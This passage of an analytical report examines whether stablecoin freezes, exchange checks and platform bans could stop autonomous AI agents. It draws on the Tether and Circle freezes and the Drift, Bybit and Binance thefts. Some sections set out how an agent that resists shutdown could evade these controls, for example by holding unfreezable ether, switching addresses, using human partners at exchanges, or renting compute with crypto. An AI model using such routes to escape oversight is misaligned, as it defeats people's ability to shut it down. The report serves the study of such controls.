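A stablecoin's smart contract records the balance of each address in a table. When a holder sends tokens, the contract lowers the sender's balance and raises the recipient's. Tether's and Circle's contracts also keep a blacklist, which they check before every transfer.

BlockSec's *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software for screening crypto payments, reproduces addBlackList, the function Tether uses to freeze USDT. It only marks an address as blacklisted and records the change publicly. The contract then rejects any transfer of USDT from that address. Only the contract's owner wallet, which Tether controls, can call the function. Tether doesn't need the holder's key or consent, so, as *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026) warns, a business can lose control of its USDT or USDC even if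 it holds its own keys. Keeping the key in a TEE doesn't prevent a freeze either.

AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* explains that Circle's USDC contract blocks transfers both to and from a frozen address, while Tether's USDT contract blocks only transfers from it. If an agent's address is frozen, customers paying in USDC will notice that their payments fail, but payments in USDT will still arrive and the agent won't be able to spend them. By August 2026, people had paid $918 million into addresses that Tether had already frozen, according to *The Tether Freeze Regime*, an audit by the blockchain data company Bitquery.

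A freeze covers one token at one address on one blockchain, so the holder can still move ether from the same address. Tether keeps separate blacklists for Ethereum and for Tron, a low-fee blockchain that carries most USDT payments.

Tether can also take frozen money away. Its destroyBlackFunds function sets a frozen address's balance to zero, and another function creates new USDT in Tether's own wallet, which Tether can send to a victim or a government. Tether can therefore return stolen money without the thief's key, even if the thief is an agent that keeps its key in a TEE. According to BlockSec, a freeze needs no court order, but destroying and reissuing tokens typically does. Tether had destroyed $1.43 billion of USDT by August 2026, though the public record doesn't show how much of it went back to victims.

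AMLBot writes that Circle has no procedure for destroying and reissuing tokens, so frozen USDC cannot move until Circle lifts the freeze. *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers* (Stone, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the Justice Department asked a court for ownership of more than $1.1 billion in frozen USDC. The case may soon test this limit, because Circle will need some way to replace the tokens if the thieves still hold the keys.

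Tether's freezes are also delayed, because the wallet that owns the contract needs signatures from several people. A freeze takes effect only after one of them proposes it and enough others approve. The proposal is public, so the target has some warning. BlockSec examined 8,310 proposals that Tether carried out between November 2017 and February 2026. In 449 of them (about 5%), the targets moved a total of $215.5 million out before the freeze took effect. Their median reaction time was 77 minutes, but in the largest case $37.3 million left in under four minutes. The delay would matter more against an agent, which can watch the blockchain day and night, than against people who aren't paying attention.

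According to AMLBot, Tether has confirmed the delay and defends it as a safeguard against freezes by a single person. Bitquery instead describes a single key that needs no other approval. Both accounts can be correct if Bitquery means only what the contract requires, since the contract has one owner and that owner is a shared wallet.

### Two very different records

Tether freezes far more addresses than Circle does.

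| | Tether | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses frozen, 2023–2025 (AMLBot) | 7,268 | 372 |
| Value frozen, 2023–2025 (AMLBot) | $3.29 billion | $109 million |
| Addresses ever frozen on Ethereum, to August 2026 (Bitquery) | 3,058 | 808 |
| Share of those addresses later released (Bitquery) | 11.3% | 27.6% |

AMLBot says Tether has frozen about thirty times as many addresses as Circle and about thirty times as much value. The ratio is right for value, but AMLBot's own figures give about 19.5 to one for addresses. Part of the gap may reflect where criminals keep their money, since Tether's token is more than twice as large as Circle's and circulates widely on Tron.

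Tether's freezes have accelerated. BlockSec counts $1.66 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.26 billion in all of 2025. A few big cases account for much of this, including $344 million that Tether froze in April 2026 at two Tron addresses, which the U.S. Treasury then identified as property of Iran's central bank. By 12 August, Bitquery had counted 11,045 addresses that Tether had frozen, 7,987 of them on Tron. Tether had since released 1,303, leaving 9,742 frozen. BlockSec separately counted 9,597 in late July, so the totals are probably reliable.

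Tether doesn't publish its reasons for freezing addresses, so it is hard to tell who prompts the freezes. BlockSec attributes most of the frozen addresses to Tether's own fraud detection, because the 4,163 addresses frozen in 2025 far exceed any published count of police requests or sanctions list matches. But one request can name dozens of addresses. Tether reported in April 2026 that it had worked on over 2,300 cases with more than 340 law enforcement agencies, and that nearly half of the $4.4 billion it had frozen was connected with American authorities.

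Estimates of how often Tether lifts a freeze also vary. BlockSec found that Tether had released 3.6% of the addresses it froze in 2025 by the end of that year, while Bitquery found that it had released 11.8% of all addresses frozen since 2017. BlockSec's figure is lower largely because it counts only releases made in the same year as the freeze, and the median release on Ethereum took 386 days. Bitquery's figure is the better guide to the share of freezes Tether eventually lifts, and it will rise if Tether releases more of the recently frozen addresses.

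### How much had already left

A freeze catches only the money still at the address. Bitquery's audit tried to measure this amount by adding up every USDT transfer in and out of each address until the freeze, because blockchains don't store past balances. Bitquery then checked this method against 2,288 balances that Tether had destroyed, for which the contract publishes exact amounts. Over 99% matched to the cent.

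Bitquery sorted the addresses by how long after first receiving funds they were frozen, and calculated what share of all the money received had left before the freeze.

| Time from first receipt to freeze | Already gone on Ethereum | Already gone on Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

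Bitquery's claim that most of the money is still there if Tether acts within a week holds for Ethereum but not for Tron, where Tether makes most of its freezes. In 2026, only 20.7% of freezes on Ethereum and 18.1% on Tron came within a week of the first receipt.

These figures don't measure Tether's reaction time, because they count from when an address first receives money, not from when anything suspicious happens. Suppose someone uses an address honestly for five months, then receives stolen money, and Tether freezes the address an hour later. The audit would record a five-month delay and count the person's earlier rent and grocery payments as money that escaped the freeze. Bitquery acknowledges that the outflows include ordinary spending. An agent that earned $20 a day and spent $15 of it on bills would have spent 75% of its receipts whenever the freeze came, even if it wasn't trying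 to avoid one.

The percentages also depend heavily on a few very busy addresses. Ten addresses received 29.4% of all the money sent to the frozen Ethereum addresses, and each passed on more than 97% of what it received. No money had left the median frozen Ethereum address. So a freeze can be completely effective against someone who hoards money and nearly useless against someone who passes it on, even if the issuer is equally quick. By Bitquery's count, $629 million of the money that got away went to addresses that Tether froze later.

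Tether does much better when someone else identifies the target. It had frozen all 180 of the addresses on the American sanctions list that are on the two blockchains. Bitquery concludes that the delays elsewhere come from the difficulty of finding addresses, not indifference. This is plausible, but the audit dropped an attempt to measure how soon Tether froze each address after it was listed, so it doesn't show how fast Tether acts on the list.

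An issuer that wants to freeze an agent's money also has difficulty identifying it. Nothing on a blockchain marks an address as belonging to an agent, and most of the projects that Yu and colleagues examined had no public wallet address. If an agent steals, its victims will trace the money and complain, but an issuer may never learn of an agent that only resists being shut down.

### Eight hours in April 2026

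The theft from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, shows what can happen when an issuer has plenty of warning. On 1 April 2026, hackers with suspected links to North Korea took about $285 million. Kubinec (2026) reports in *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift* that they converted other stolen tokens into USDC. They then moved the money from Solana to Ethereum and exchanged it for ether, which nobody can freeze.

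The most detailed timeline is in the *Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Joshua McCollum and other Drift depositors filed against Circle in May. It is one side's account, but the transfers are public.

| Eastern time, 1 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:15 | The theft begins; the thieves drain the exchange in about 12 minutes |
| 12:15 | The crypto investor Mert Mumtaz publicly asks someone from Circle to get in touch |
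| 12:45 | SwapKit, a company that makes tools for moving tokens between blockchains, disables its Solana connection |
| 14:10 | Drift reports unusual activity and tells users not to deposit |
| 14:58 | Drift confirms that it is under attack |
| About 19:15 | The thieves finish moving the USDC |

The thieves moved the USDC to Ethereum through Circle's own Cross-Chain Transfer Protocol, which destroys USDC on one blockchain and, once a Circle system signs a confirmation, creates the same amount on another. Circle could have blacklisted the thieves' addresses or withheld its signature, but its system processed over $230 million in more than 100 transfers over about eight hours. The investigator ZachXBT said Circle had six hours to act, according to The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover*.

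If the thieves moved the money at a steady pace, Circle could still have frozen about $201 million at 12:15 and about $123 million at 14:58. These are upper limits on what a freeze would have saved, because the thieves might have switched to another token as soon as Circle froze one address.

Smaller companies did act. According to the depositors, USDT0, which runs a similar service for Tether's token, suspended that service within 29 minutes of the theft, and Ondo Finance froze $537,000 of its own token.

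The thieves converted stolen tokens that may have been harder to trace or freeze into USDC, which Circle could have frozen with a single transaction, and held it for hours. The depositors think the thieves were confident that Circle wouldn't intervene, and point to an earlier case in which it let $61 million of stolen USDC move between blockchains and didn't blacklist the wallet until a month later. If the depositors are right, Circle's ability to freeze USDC didn't deter the thieves because they didn't expect Circle to use it.

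### The argument over waiting for an order

Circle's chief strategy officer, Dante Disparte, answered the critics on 10 April (Okoth, 2026, *Circle Explains Why It Didn’t Freeze Stolen USDC*). In his statement, *When Open Systems Are Tested* (Circle, 2026), he said that Circle freezes funds only "when we are legally compelled by an appropriate authority". The chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, later said that freezing funds at the company's own discretion would create a "moral quandary".

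Circle bases its case on property rights. A company that can freeze anyone's money whenever it sees fit can also do so by mistake or under government pressure, and the holder gets no hearing first. The rule that slowed Circle's response to the thieves also protects everyone else who holds USDC. Disparte adds that the law lags behind the technology, and asks for a safe harbour that would legally protect issuers when they act quickly against crime.

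Tether's record gives some support to these worries. The 1,303 addresses it has released held $751 million when it froze them, and half of those on Ethereum stayed frozen for more than a year. Bitquery concludes that Tether froze them by mistake, because labelling services had flagged only four of the addresses as illicit. But the services also hadn't flagged about 95% of the addresses that are still frozen, which weakens that evidence. Some releases may have followed a settlement or the end of an investigation. Still, any holder who did nothing wrong and waited 386 days to regain access to their money was harmed.

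Tether also faces a lawsuit for freezing $44.7 million in April 2025 at the request of Bulgarian police. The Texas firm Riverstone Consultancy argues that the police and Tether skipped the procedures for international requests.

Waiting for an order doesn't prevent mistakes. On 23 March 2026, nine days before the Drift theft, Circle froze 16 wallets in connection with a sealed civil lawsuit, and it has since released at least one. Circle has reversed a larger share of its freezes than Tether has, which could mean that its freezes are wrong more often or that it is better at correcting them. The percentages alone don't show which.

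Bloomberg analyst James Seyffart, quoted by ForkLog, calls Circle's position a weak excuse and argues that an issuer with the power to freeze should use it on hacked funds. He doesn't address the difficulty of deciding within minutes which funds were hacked. The depositors have a stronger argument because the stolen funds in their case were easy to identify. The victim had publicly confirmed the theft, and a brand-new wallet was sending millions of dollars at a time.

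The due-process argument is stronger against a long freeze than a short one. If an issuer froze suspicious money for two days while a court considered the matter, a mistake would usually do the holder little harm. If the issuer waited for the court before freezing, the holder could exchange the money for ether, which nobody could reverse. Bloomberg Government's *Stablecoin Oversight Poses Challenges as Digital Currency Grows* separates the freeze itself, which stops money from moving, from the questions of who controls the money, how long the freeze should last and who finally gets the money. An issuer could freeze the money quickly and leave those questions to a judge. Circle's request for a safe harbour suggests it would accept something like this if the law protected it.

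Customers gave Circle only a small commercial reason to change. Tether offered up to $127.5 million to help Drift recover, and Drift switched from USDC to USDT. But on the day after Tether's announcement, the supply of each token on Solana barely changed.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law signed in July 2025, is compatible with both Tether's readiness to freeze funds early and Circle's practice of waiting. According to BlockSec, the Act treats issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, so they need an anti-money-laundering programme. They must also screen for sanctioned parties and be technically able to block, freeze and reject illicit transactions. But Noda (2026) points out in *Circle Had 6 Hours to Freeze $285M in Stolen USDC* that the law doesn't require issuers to freeze funds in real time without an order.

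The Act requires issuers to obey lawful orders to freeze, seize or destroy tokens, which must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity. This works less well for an agent than for a bank account, because an order that lists the agent's current address may not cover one it creates the next day. If an agent has broken no law, a court would probably have no grounds for an order, however hard the agent was to shut down.

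### Freezes within the hour

Both issuers moved much faster when hackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* that the attack began just after 4 p.m. New York time and that the security researcher Taylor Monahan contacted Tether at 4:38. Tether and Circle started freezing funds within the next half hour. In the Drift case, Circle still hadn't acted almost seven hours after the first public warning.

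Circle eventually froze $1.1 billion, ten times the amount AMLBot counted it freezing in 2023–2025. Chowdhary's *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (2026) reports that Tether announced a freeze of $1.567 billion, but that some accounts give $975 million. The lower figure may cover only the first batch. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze $971 million within 37 minutes of the main theft.

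Weeks and Kharif write that Circle had insisted on court orders "until recently", and that requests from Binance and the American government prompted both companies to act. Circle may have treated the government's request as sufficient authority, in which case it interpreted its old policy loosely but didn't abandon it. After the freeze, an Abu Dhabi court ordered Circle and 17 other firms to keep the stolen tokens frozen, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026). The American forfeiture case followed later in November. Circle's critics had wanted roughly this order in April, with the freeze first and the court proceedings afterwards.

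A smaller case might not get the same treatment. This was the largest cryptocurrency theft ever, the victim was the world's biggest exchange, and a government was asking. If an agent defrauded a few hundred people of $50,000, none of these reasons to prioritise the case would apply. In acting quickly, the issuers also froze some wallets that did not belong to the hackers, according to Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*.

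### What a frozen agent could spend instead

Binance counted $2.85 billion, about 45% of its losses, as frozen or intercepted. The thieves still held around $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them. Escaping the freeze was expensive. *Binance's $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) describes one case in which they exchanged $325 million of USDT for about $285 million of ether, a loss of over 12%. Much of that loss presumably came from exchanging such a large sum in a hurry. An agent with a few thousand dollars would lose a far smaller share.

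Suppose Tether or Circle would freeze an agent's stablecoins with probability 0.9, but the agent also holds ether, which no issuer can freeze. In the formula for P(stop), the probability of losing both is 0.9 × 0 = 0. Freezes alone therefore cannot take all of the agent's money, but they can still stop it if its suppliers accept only stablecoins and it cannot exchange its ether for them.

Some agents already keep most of their savings in assets that Tether and Circle can't freeze, as Truth Terminal seems to have done with its tribute tokens. But an agent that gives up stablecoins to avoid a freeze risks its money losing value just when a bill is due.

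If an agent has other funds, a freeze works like a one-time confiscation. Suppose an agent costs $15 a day to run, earns nothing, and holds $3,000 in USDC and $600 in ether. Freezing the USDC reduces the time it can keep running from 240 days to 40, assuming it can still pay its suppliers. If the agent instead earns $15 a day and can receive the money at a new address, it loses the USDC but keeps running.

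The issuer would then have to find the new address and freeze that as well. This is easiest when the agent sells services, because it has to give customers a payment address, which the issuer can see too. An agent that runs on savings or stolen money has no customers, so it doesn't have to give out an address.

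## Exchanges as the way out to ordinary money: the Bybit and Binance thefts

Landlords and electricity companies rarely accept ether or bitcoin. To spend them as dollars, a holder normally has to sell them through an off-ramp, usually an exchange, which can ask for the seller's name, refuse the trade or hold on to the coins. North Korean hackers have tested this barrier with two very large thefts from exchanges, Bybit in February 2025 and Binance in October 2026.

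### Why regulators watch the exchanges

Regulators can't supervise anonymous wallets, but they can supervise an exchange that handles dollars, because it has an office, a licence and a bank account that it could lose. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the U.S. Treasury that polices money laundering, made this distinction official in its 2013 guidance. As Allen and colleagues summarise it, the guidance separates users of virtual currency from exchangers, who trade it for others as a business, and administrators, who issue and redeem it. Users include ordinary holders and miners who spend what they have mined. Only exchangers and administrators count as money transmitters, which must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious activity.

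Exchanges mainly rely on identifying their customers. Before opening an account, an exchange collects the customer's name, date of birth and address, compares them with an identity document and checks whether the customer is on sanctions lists. Later, it screens deposits against lists of cryptocurrency addresses that tracing companies have linked to crime.

The travel rule requires an exchange sending money to another institution to pass on the names of the sender and the recipient. The threshold is $3,000 in the United States, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, recommends no more than $1,000. If the money goes to a self-held wallet, there is no institution to receive the names. Many of an agent's payments would also fall below the threshold, since two months of running costs at OpenLife's $15 a day come to about $900.

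The FATF's definition of a regulated business covers more than converting cryptocurrency to ordinary money. According to *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, the definition also includes exchanging one cryptocurrency for another, transferring cryptocurrency, storing it for customers and providing financial services for the sale of a new token.

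Nobody wrote these rules with agents in mind. An agent that spends its own cryptocurrency behaves like what FinCEN calls a user, so it has none of a money transmitter's duties. But it has no identity document, so an exchange that checks documents properly refuses it by default, while most other suppliers have to notice an agent before they can refuse it. A person can get around this check by opening the account for the agent.

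### When an agent needs an exchange

An agent needs ordinary money only if a supplier insists on it, as a cloud company that bills a credit card does, or if a person wants to profit. Some sellers take stablecoins through x402, and some hosts accept cryptocurrency. If all of an agent's suppliers accept such payments, off-ramps are not one of the necessary functions in the formula for P(stop), and even an exchange that always refused to convert the agent's funds would not raise the probability of stopping the agent.

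An exchange can still affect an agent that never uses one. A host that accepts cryptocurrency usually has to pay for electricity in ordinary money, so it sells the agent's coins on an exchange. If it expects to lose a fraction q of them to refusals and freezes, it has to charge 1/(1 − q) times as much to earn the same amount. With q = 0.2, a day of hosting priced at $15 would rise to $18.75. The host faces these losses only if the exchange has linked the agent's address to something illegal.

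When a person cashes out an agent's profits through an exchange, the police can learn their name from the exchange's identity checks. That doesn't switch the agent off, but it makes launching a criminal agent riskier. However, the person may be able to profit without the agent's own money, by buying its token early and selling it for more, which looks like an ordinary trade.

### Bybit: following the money without stopping it

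On 21 February 2025, the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor stole nearly $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the Dubai-based exchange Bybit. Bybit offered rewards for help in recovering the money, and its chief executive, Ben Zhou, published running totals. The first set of figures below comes from ForkLog (2025), the second from ForkLog's *Ben Zhou* (2025), and the third from Zhou's update of 21 April.

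| Date in 2025 | Traceable | Lost from view | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March | 88.87% | 7.59% | 3.54% |
| 21 April | 68.57% | 27.59% | 3.84% |

Investigators could still follow the coins counted as "traceable", but could not necessarily recover them. The share they had lost track of first fell, presumably because they picked up some trails again, and then rose. On 4 March Zhou called that week and the following ones critical for freezing the coins, because they would start to reach exchanges and private traders. Over the next seven weeks, the frozen amount grew by only roughly $12 million out of $1.4 billion.

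The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of governments that tracks sanctions on North Korea, reports that the thieves had turned all of the money into ordinary currency by September 2025. That claim rests on unpublished information from one of the governments, and "all" can't be exactly right if the 3.84% stayed frozen. Even with a generous allowance for error, most of the money got out within about seven months of the theft, although investigators could follow almost nine-tenths of it in March. The law was not the obstacle, because United Nations resolutions already require every member state to freeze assets belonging to the North Korean intelligence agency behind the group, as the team points out.

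The exchange eXch, which swapped cryptocurrencies without asking for identification, openly refused Bybit's request to block the stolen coins and complained that Bybit had damaged its reputation. Benzinga reports that by 4 March investigators had lost track of 79,655 ether, worth about $200 million, through eXch. That was more than three-quarters of everything they had lost track of. On 17 April eXch announced that it would close on 1 May, and on 30 April German police seized its servers and about €34 million in cryptocurrency. The police shut down an exchange that other thieves might have used, but they did so 68 days after the Bybit theft.

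A thief needs only one willing exchange, even if many others refuse. Suppose the thief can try ten exchanges, each of which would refuse the stolen funds with probability 0.9. The probability that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35%, if they decide independently, but 90% if they work from the same list and always decide alike. Owen and També recommend secure channels through which banks, regulators and crypto businesses can share suspicious addresses. Sharing addresses would make exchanges' decisions more alike, but it would not stop an exchange like eXch from ignoring the list.

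The thieves also had a lot of human help. Owen and També cite the investigation company ZeroShadow, which found that a network of launderers and private traders, many of them Chinese nationals, worked around the clock to cash out the Bybit money. In some cases a third party buys the stolen coins at a discount and takes on the risk of selling them. DL News reports that Russian brokers cashed out at least $60 million and that a partner in Hong Kong helped convert over $100 million. To an exchange, such a broker may look like a customer with genuine documents and no obvious connection to the hackers.

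Large regulated exchanges have also let suspicious money through. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that Binance accounts took in more than $400 million from Cambodia's Huione Group after Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking American anti-money-laundering law. Another $900 million reached Binance accounts in 2025 from a different platform that North Korean hackers were using. Some of that money probably belonged to the platform's other customers, but the guilty plea had given Binance good reason to be careful.

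Closing an off-ramp can take even longer than closing eXch did. Huione's payment business, Huione Pay, exchanged customers' cryptocurrency for ordinary money. In July 2024, Tether froze tokens in a Huione Pay wallet that had reportedly received about $35 million from an earlier North Korean theft. Cambodia's central bank announced Huione Pay's liquidation 17 months later, in December 2025.

### Binance: a fast freeze and a long wait

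The theft from Binance on 29 October 2026 was more than four times as large as the Bybit theft, at about $6.3 billion, but this time the freezing began within the hour. EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026) reports a count of blockchain data that put the frozen assets at about $3 billion by the next afternoon, less than 24 hours after the attack began. Later totals were slightly lower. Sinkewicz's *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto after massive North Korean* (2026) gives more than $2.7 billion on 12 November, and the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) gives over $2.9 billion frozen, seized or returned with American help on 23 November. So nearly all of the freezing happened on the first day.

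Exchanges probably froze only a small part of the money stopped after the Binance theft. Tether and Circle announced freezes totaling about $2.7 billion, which leaves about $0.2 billion for everyone else if Tether's figure is right. Their freezes also explain most of the contrast with Bybit, where only 3.54% was frozen after four weeks, compared with about 45% at Binance. Bybit had lost mainly ether, so investigators depended on exchanges and other services to freeze it.

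American agencies then took legal control of part of the frozen money. Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that the FBI said on 12 November it had seized more than $1.2 billion. The Justice Department's forfeiture case over $1.1 billion followed eleven days later. These sums probably overlap with each other and with the issuers' freezes, so they can't be added together.

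Even the forfeiture application was quick by past standards. WMAL (2025) describes two applications to forfeit a total of $15.1 million in USDT, which the FBI had seized from a North Korean group in March 2025. The thefts behind those applications took place in July and November 2023, and three of the thefts alone brought in about $275 million.

Very little of the Binance money has demonstrably gone back to its owner. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) cites an independent investigator's estimate that about $32 million, or 0.5% of the loss, had been recovered by 22 November. Even that is doubtful, because the estimate refers to coins on Arbitrum, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, whose emergency council moved them to a protected wallet. Nobody can release them without a vote by Arbitrum's governing organisation. The council's action shows that on some blockchains a small group of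 people can take coins away from a holder without the holder's key.

By 13 November, Binance had replaced its customers' assets using its own money and insurance funds. It ended its freeze on cryptocurrency withdrawals on 27 November, according to *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (Cabral, 2026). The "recovery" in that headline means the restoration of Binance's service and reserves, not the return of the stolen coins. Innocent customers may have been unable to withdraw their cryptocurrency for up to four weeks, although Binance presumably needed some of that time to secure its systems.

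Exchanges still face their main test, which is to stop the thieves from cashing out their remaining ether and bitcoin. On 20 November the tracing company Elliptic saw few signs that they had turned the proceeds into usable cash. That is encouraging but early, since the Bybit thieves had about seven months to do so.

Exchanges also have to check a fast-growing list of addresses. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) gives Elliptic's count on 3 November as 12,000 wallets, and by 20 November it was over 27,000, an increase of nearly 900 a day. On 18 November, Binance obtained a freezing order in Abu Dhabi that covers up to $6.5 billion and about 26,000 addresses. The address list can be updated, so Binance doesn't need a new order each time the money moves. An updatable order would also help against an agent that keeps changing wallets.

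Some services will not act on such a list. *Binance hack* (Reiner, 2026) reports Elliptic's finding that a bitcoin-mixing service refuses to block the stolen coins. The service never holds customers' coins, and operators of such services can argue that they only provide software and are not money transmitters. Roman Storm's conviction over Tornado Cash suggests that an American jury may not accept that argument, but a conviction comes years too late to stop the transfers.

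### Would an agent do better than the thieves?

In several ways an agent would be easier to stop than the North Korean thieves, who had a state to protect them from arrest, brokers with bank accounts, and no need to hurry. The 18,270 bitcoin they took directly from Binance hadn't moved by 20 November, and holding them cost nothing. An agent with $600 and spending $15 a day has 40 days. If its suppliers wanted ordinary money and cashing out took even a quarter as long as it took the Bybit thieves, the agent would run out of money first.

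Selling at a discount would also hurt an agent more than it hurts thieves, who paid nothing for their coins and can profit at almost any price. The agent in the earlier example earns $200 a week and has costs of $168, so it would lose money if it had to convert all of its income at a discount of more than 16%.

An agent that relies on an exchange has to pass its checks repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that an exchange has only a 20% chance of catching the agent's account in any month. The chance of catching it at least once in a year is then 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93%. Exchanges were too slow to stop the Bybit thieves because each stolen coin had to get through only once. A slow exchange that misses an agent with monthly bills gets another chance the next month, though the agent's helper may have an account elsewhere by then.

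But most agents would be much harder to identify than the thieves. Every major tracing company was looking for the Bybit and Binance coins, but nobody is looking for the $450 a month an agent might need for its bills. If the agent earned that money by selling books or tokens, it wouldn't match any list of stolen funds. Even known criminals can move larger sums through exchanges. ICIJ found that accounts at Coinbase sent more than $700,000 to a Binance address that the Treasury attributes to a launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel, which was nearly all the address's funding.

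Exchanges have little to gain from looking harder for AI agents among their customers. Losing one small customer wouldn't hurt them, so they would probably cut off an agent if the police named it. But finding it themselves would mean questioning many people about ordinary transfers of a few hundred dollars. Stricter identity checks would also shut out people who have no documents, while an agent with a willing human partner would still pass.

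Such a partner may not be hard to find. OpenLife's researchers opened accounts for their agents, and sami's collaborators replaced the services it lost. A criminal agent would need someone willing to break the law, but it could offer to pay them, as the North Korean thieves effectively did by selling coins at a discount. Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents made decisions in moving the Binance money, so the two thefts are evidence of what people can do rather than what agents can do. Software could do much of the work of transferring coins, but an identifiable person still has to open the bank account, and the police can arrest that person.

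The agent's biggest advantage over the thieves is that it may never need a bank account. A government that steals cryptocurrency wants to buy goods, and most sellers want ordinary money. An agent mainly needs a model and a machine to run on. If it can rent both with cryptocurrency, exchanges can raise its costs but can't stop it.

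## X's suspension of ElizaOS and the move to decentralised social networks

Many crypto agents need an audience to cover their costs. Followers buy the agent's token, the proceeds pay for its model and machine, and most of what it produces is posts. Nearly all the posts by Spore.fun's original agent were replies, which showed its name to people who didn't follow it yet. For an agent like that, an audience is one of the necessary functions in the formula for P(stop), and often only X provides one. An agent that trades with its own money or sells services to other software may not need followers.

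X's best-documented refusal of service was its suspension of the makers of ElizaOS, the framework behind Spore.fun's agents and many others. The case shows that a suspension can harm a project but does little to stop software that other people are already running.

### 203 days without an account

The project's official account and the personal account of its founder, Shaw Walters, were down by 9 June 2025, according to the automatically generated chat summaries that elizaOS (2025) publishes. The official account had 149,000 followers. The team expected to wait seven to ten days, based on previous experience, but the accounts did not return until 29 December.

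X said little publicly about its reasons for the suspension. MEXC's *ElizaOS token skyrockets by 150% after its X account was restored* (2025) says the stated reason was a violation of X's terms of service. People inside the project took this to mean the rules for X's programming interface (API). Walters thought X was worried about scraping, the bulk copying of its data. elizaOS reports that the team filled out a questionnaire stating that it neither scraped nor sold X's data.

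X had some reason to worry, because ElizaOS had offered a component that let agents use X without the API. Those agents didn't need the developer keys that X uses to see who is behind a program and how much it posts. The ElizaOS team took the component offline that June, and one member guessed that X had asked them to.

About a week after the ElizaOS suspensions, X suspended the account of Pump.fun, the service through which Spore.fun's agents issued their tokens. The Defiant's *X Suspends Dozens of Memecoin Accounts, Including Pumpfun’s* reports that X also suspended Pump.fun's co-founder and at least 19 other crypto accounts in the same sweep, and lists ElizaOS among the targets. But CoinGape reported that Pump.fun's account was restored after nearly 24 hours. X gave no clear public reason for the difference in duration, so a project could hardly have predicted whether a suspension would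 last a day or half a year.

### What Eliza Labs alleged

Walters and his company, Eliza Labs, sued X in federal court in California on 27 August 2025. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025) reports that they alleged X had pressed them in the weeks before the suspension to buy an enterprise licence for $50,000 a month ($600,000 a year), and that they had declined. CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization* (2025) adds that, according to Walters, the company was already paying X over $20,000 a year.

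They also accused X of stealing ideas. They said X spent the summer asking for technical details as a condition of reinstatement, never reinstated them, and meanwhile launched similar products through its sister company xAI. One was Ani, an AI companion released in July.

The claim about the licence has some support. By 19 June, ten weeks before Eliza Labs sued, people on the project's Discord server were discussing a price of $50,000 a month. They described it as X's new price for API access and a problem for many agent developers, which makes it less likely that X invented the figure to punish Eliza Labs. The copying claim looks weaker, because ElizaOS is open source, so X could have studied the code without asking anyone, and Ani came out only about a month after the suspension. Eliza Labs could reply that it had been sharing its plans with X since well before June.

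No court decided which side was right. MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025) reports that the California judge sent the case to Texas in October because X's terms of service specify where users can sue. On 23 December, Eliza Labs and X both asked the Texas court to dismiss all claims (MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents*, 2025). On 29 December, the day the accounts came back, the court dismissed the case with prejudice, which means Eliza Labs can't bring the same claims again.

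The timing strongly suggests a deal, although MEXC found no announcement of one from either side. Eliza Labs may have bought the enterprise licence after all, but the project's purchase of access to X's API doesn't show that the company paid the $600,000. elizaOS recorded that purchase on 11 June, and in August the company was still telling the court that it had turned down the licence.

### The agents kept posting

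The suspension removed the makers of ElizaOS from X, but agents that other people had built with it kept replying there. On 14 June, five days after the makers lost their accounts, users were complaining that their agents put stray formatting codes into replies.

Some developers asked on Discord whether it was safe to leave their agents running. A team member told them that version 1.0.7 still worked and that X's free API plan was good enough if they turned off replies, as elizaOS recorded on 19 June. With replies on, an agent could soon use up the plan's monthly allowance of posts. Turning them off would have removed nearly everything that an agent like Spore.fun's posted.

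The next plan cost $200 a month. The agent in the earlier example earns $200 a week and spends $168. Paying about $46 a week for this plan would turn its weekly surplus of $32 into a loss of $14. At $50,000 a month, even the $114,072 in the original Spore.fun agent's wallet would last less than ten weeks. X can therefore drive an agent off the platform by raising prices, without identifying or suspending the agent.

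The team also kept working, and still had Discord, Telegram and its own website. According to a promotional draft from July, 53 projects using the framework were in production. But when someone asked about the release of version 2, Walters answered that it was finished and that "we'll announce it when we get the accounts back". Apparently the team didn't think enough people would see the announcement on its other channels.

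### What the silence cost

Nobody appears to have published an agent's income before and after a suspension. The closest substitute is the price of the project's token, which rose by more than 150% within a day of the accounts' return. MEXC put the token's market value after the rise at $48 million, so it had probably been worth around $19 million the day before. On his return, Walters wrote that working without X had been "really really hard" and added, "We almost died".

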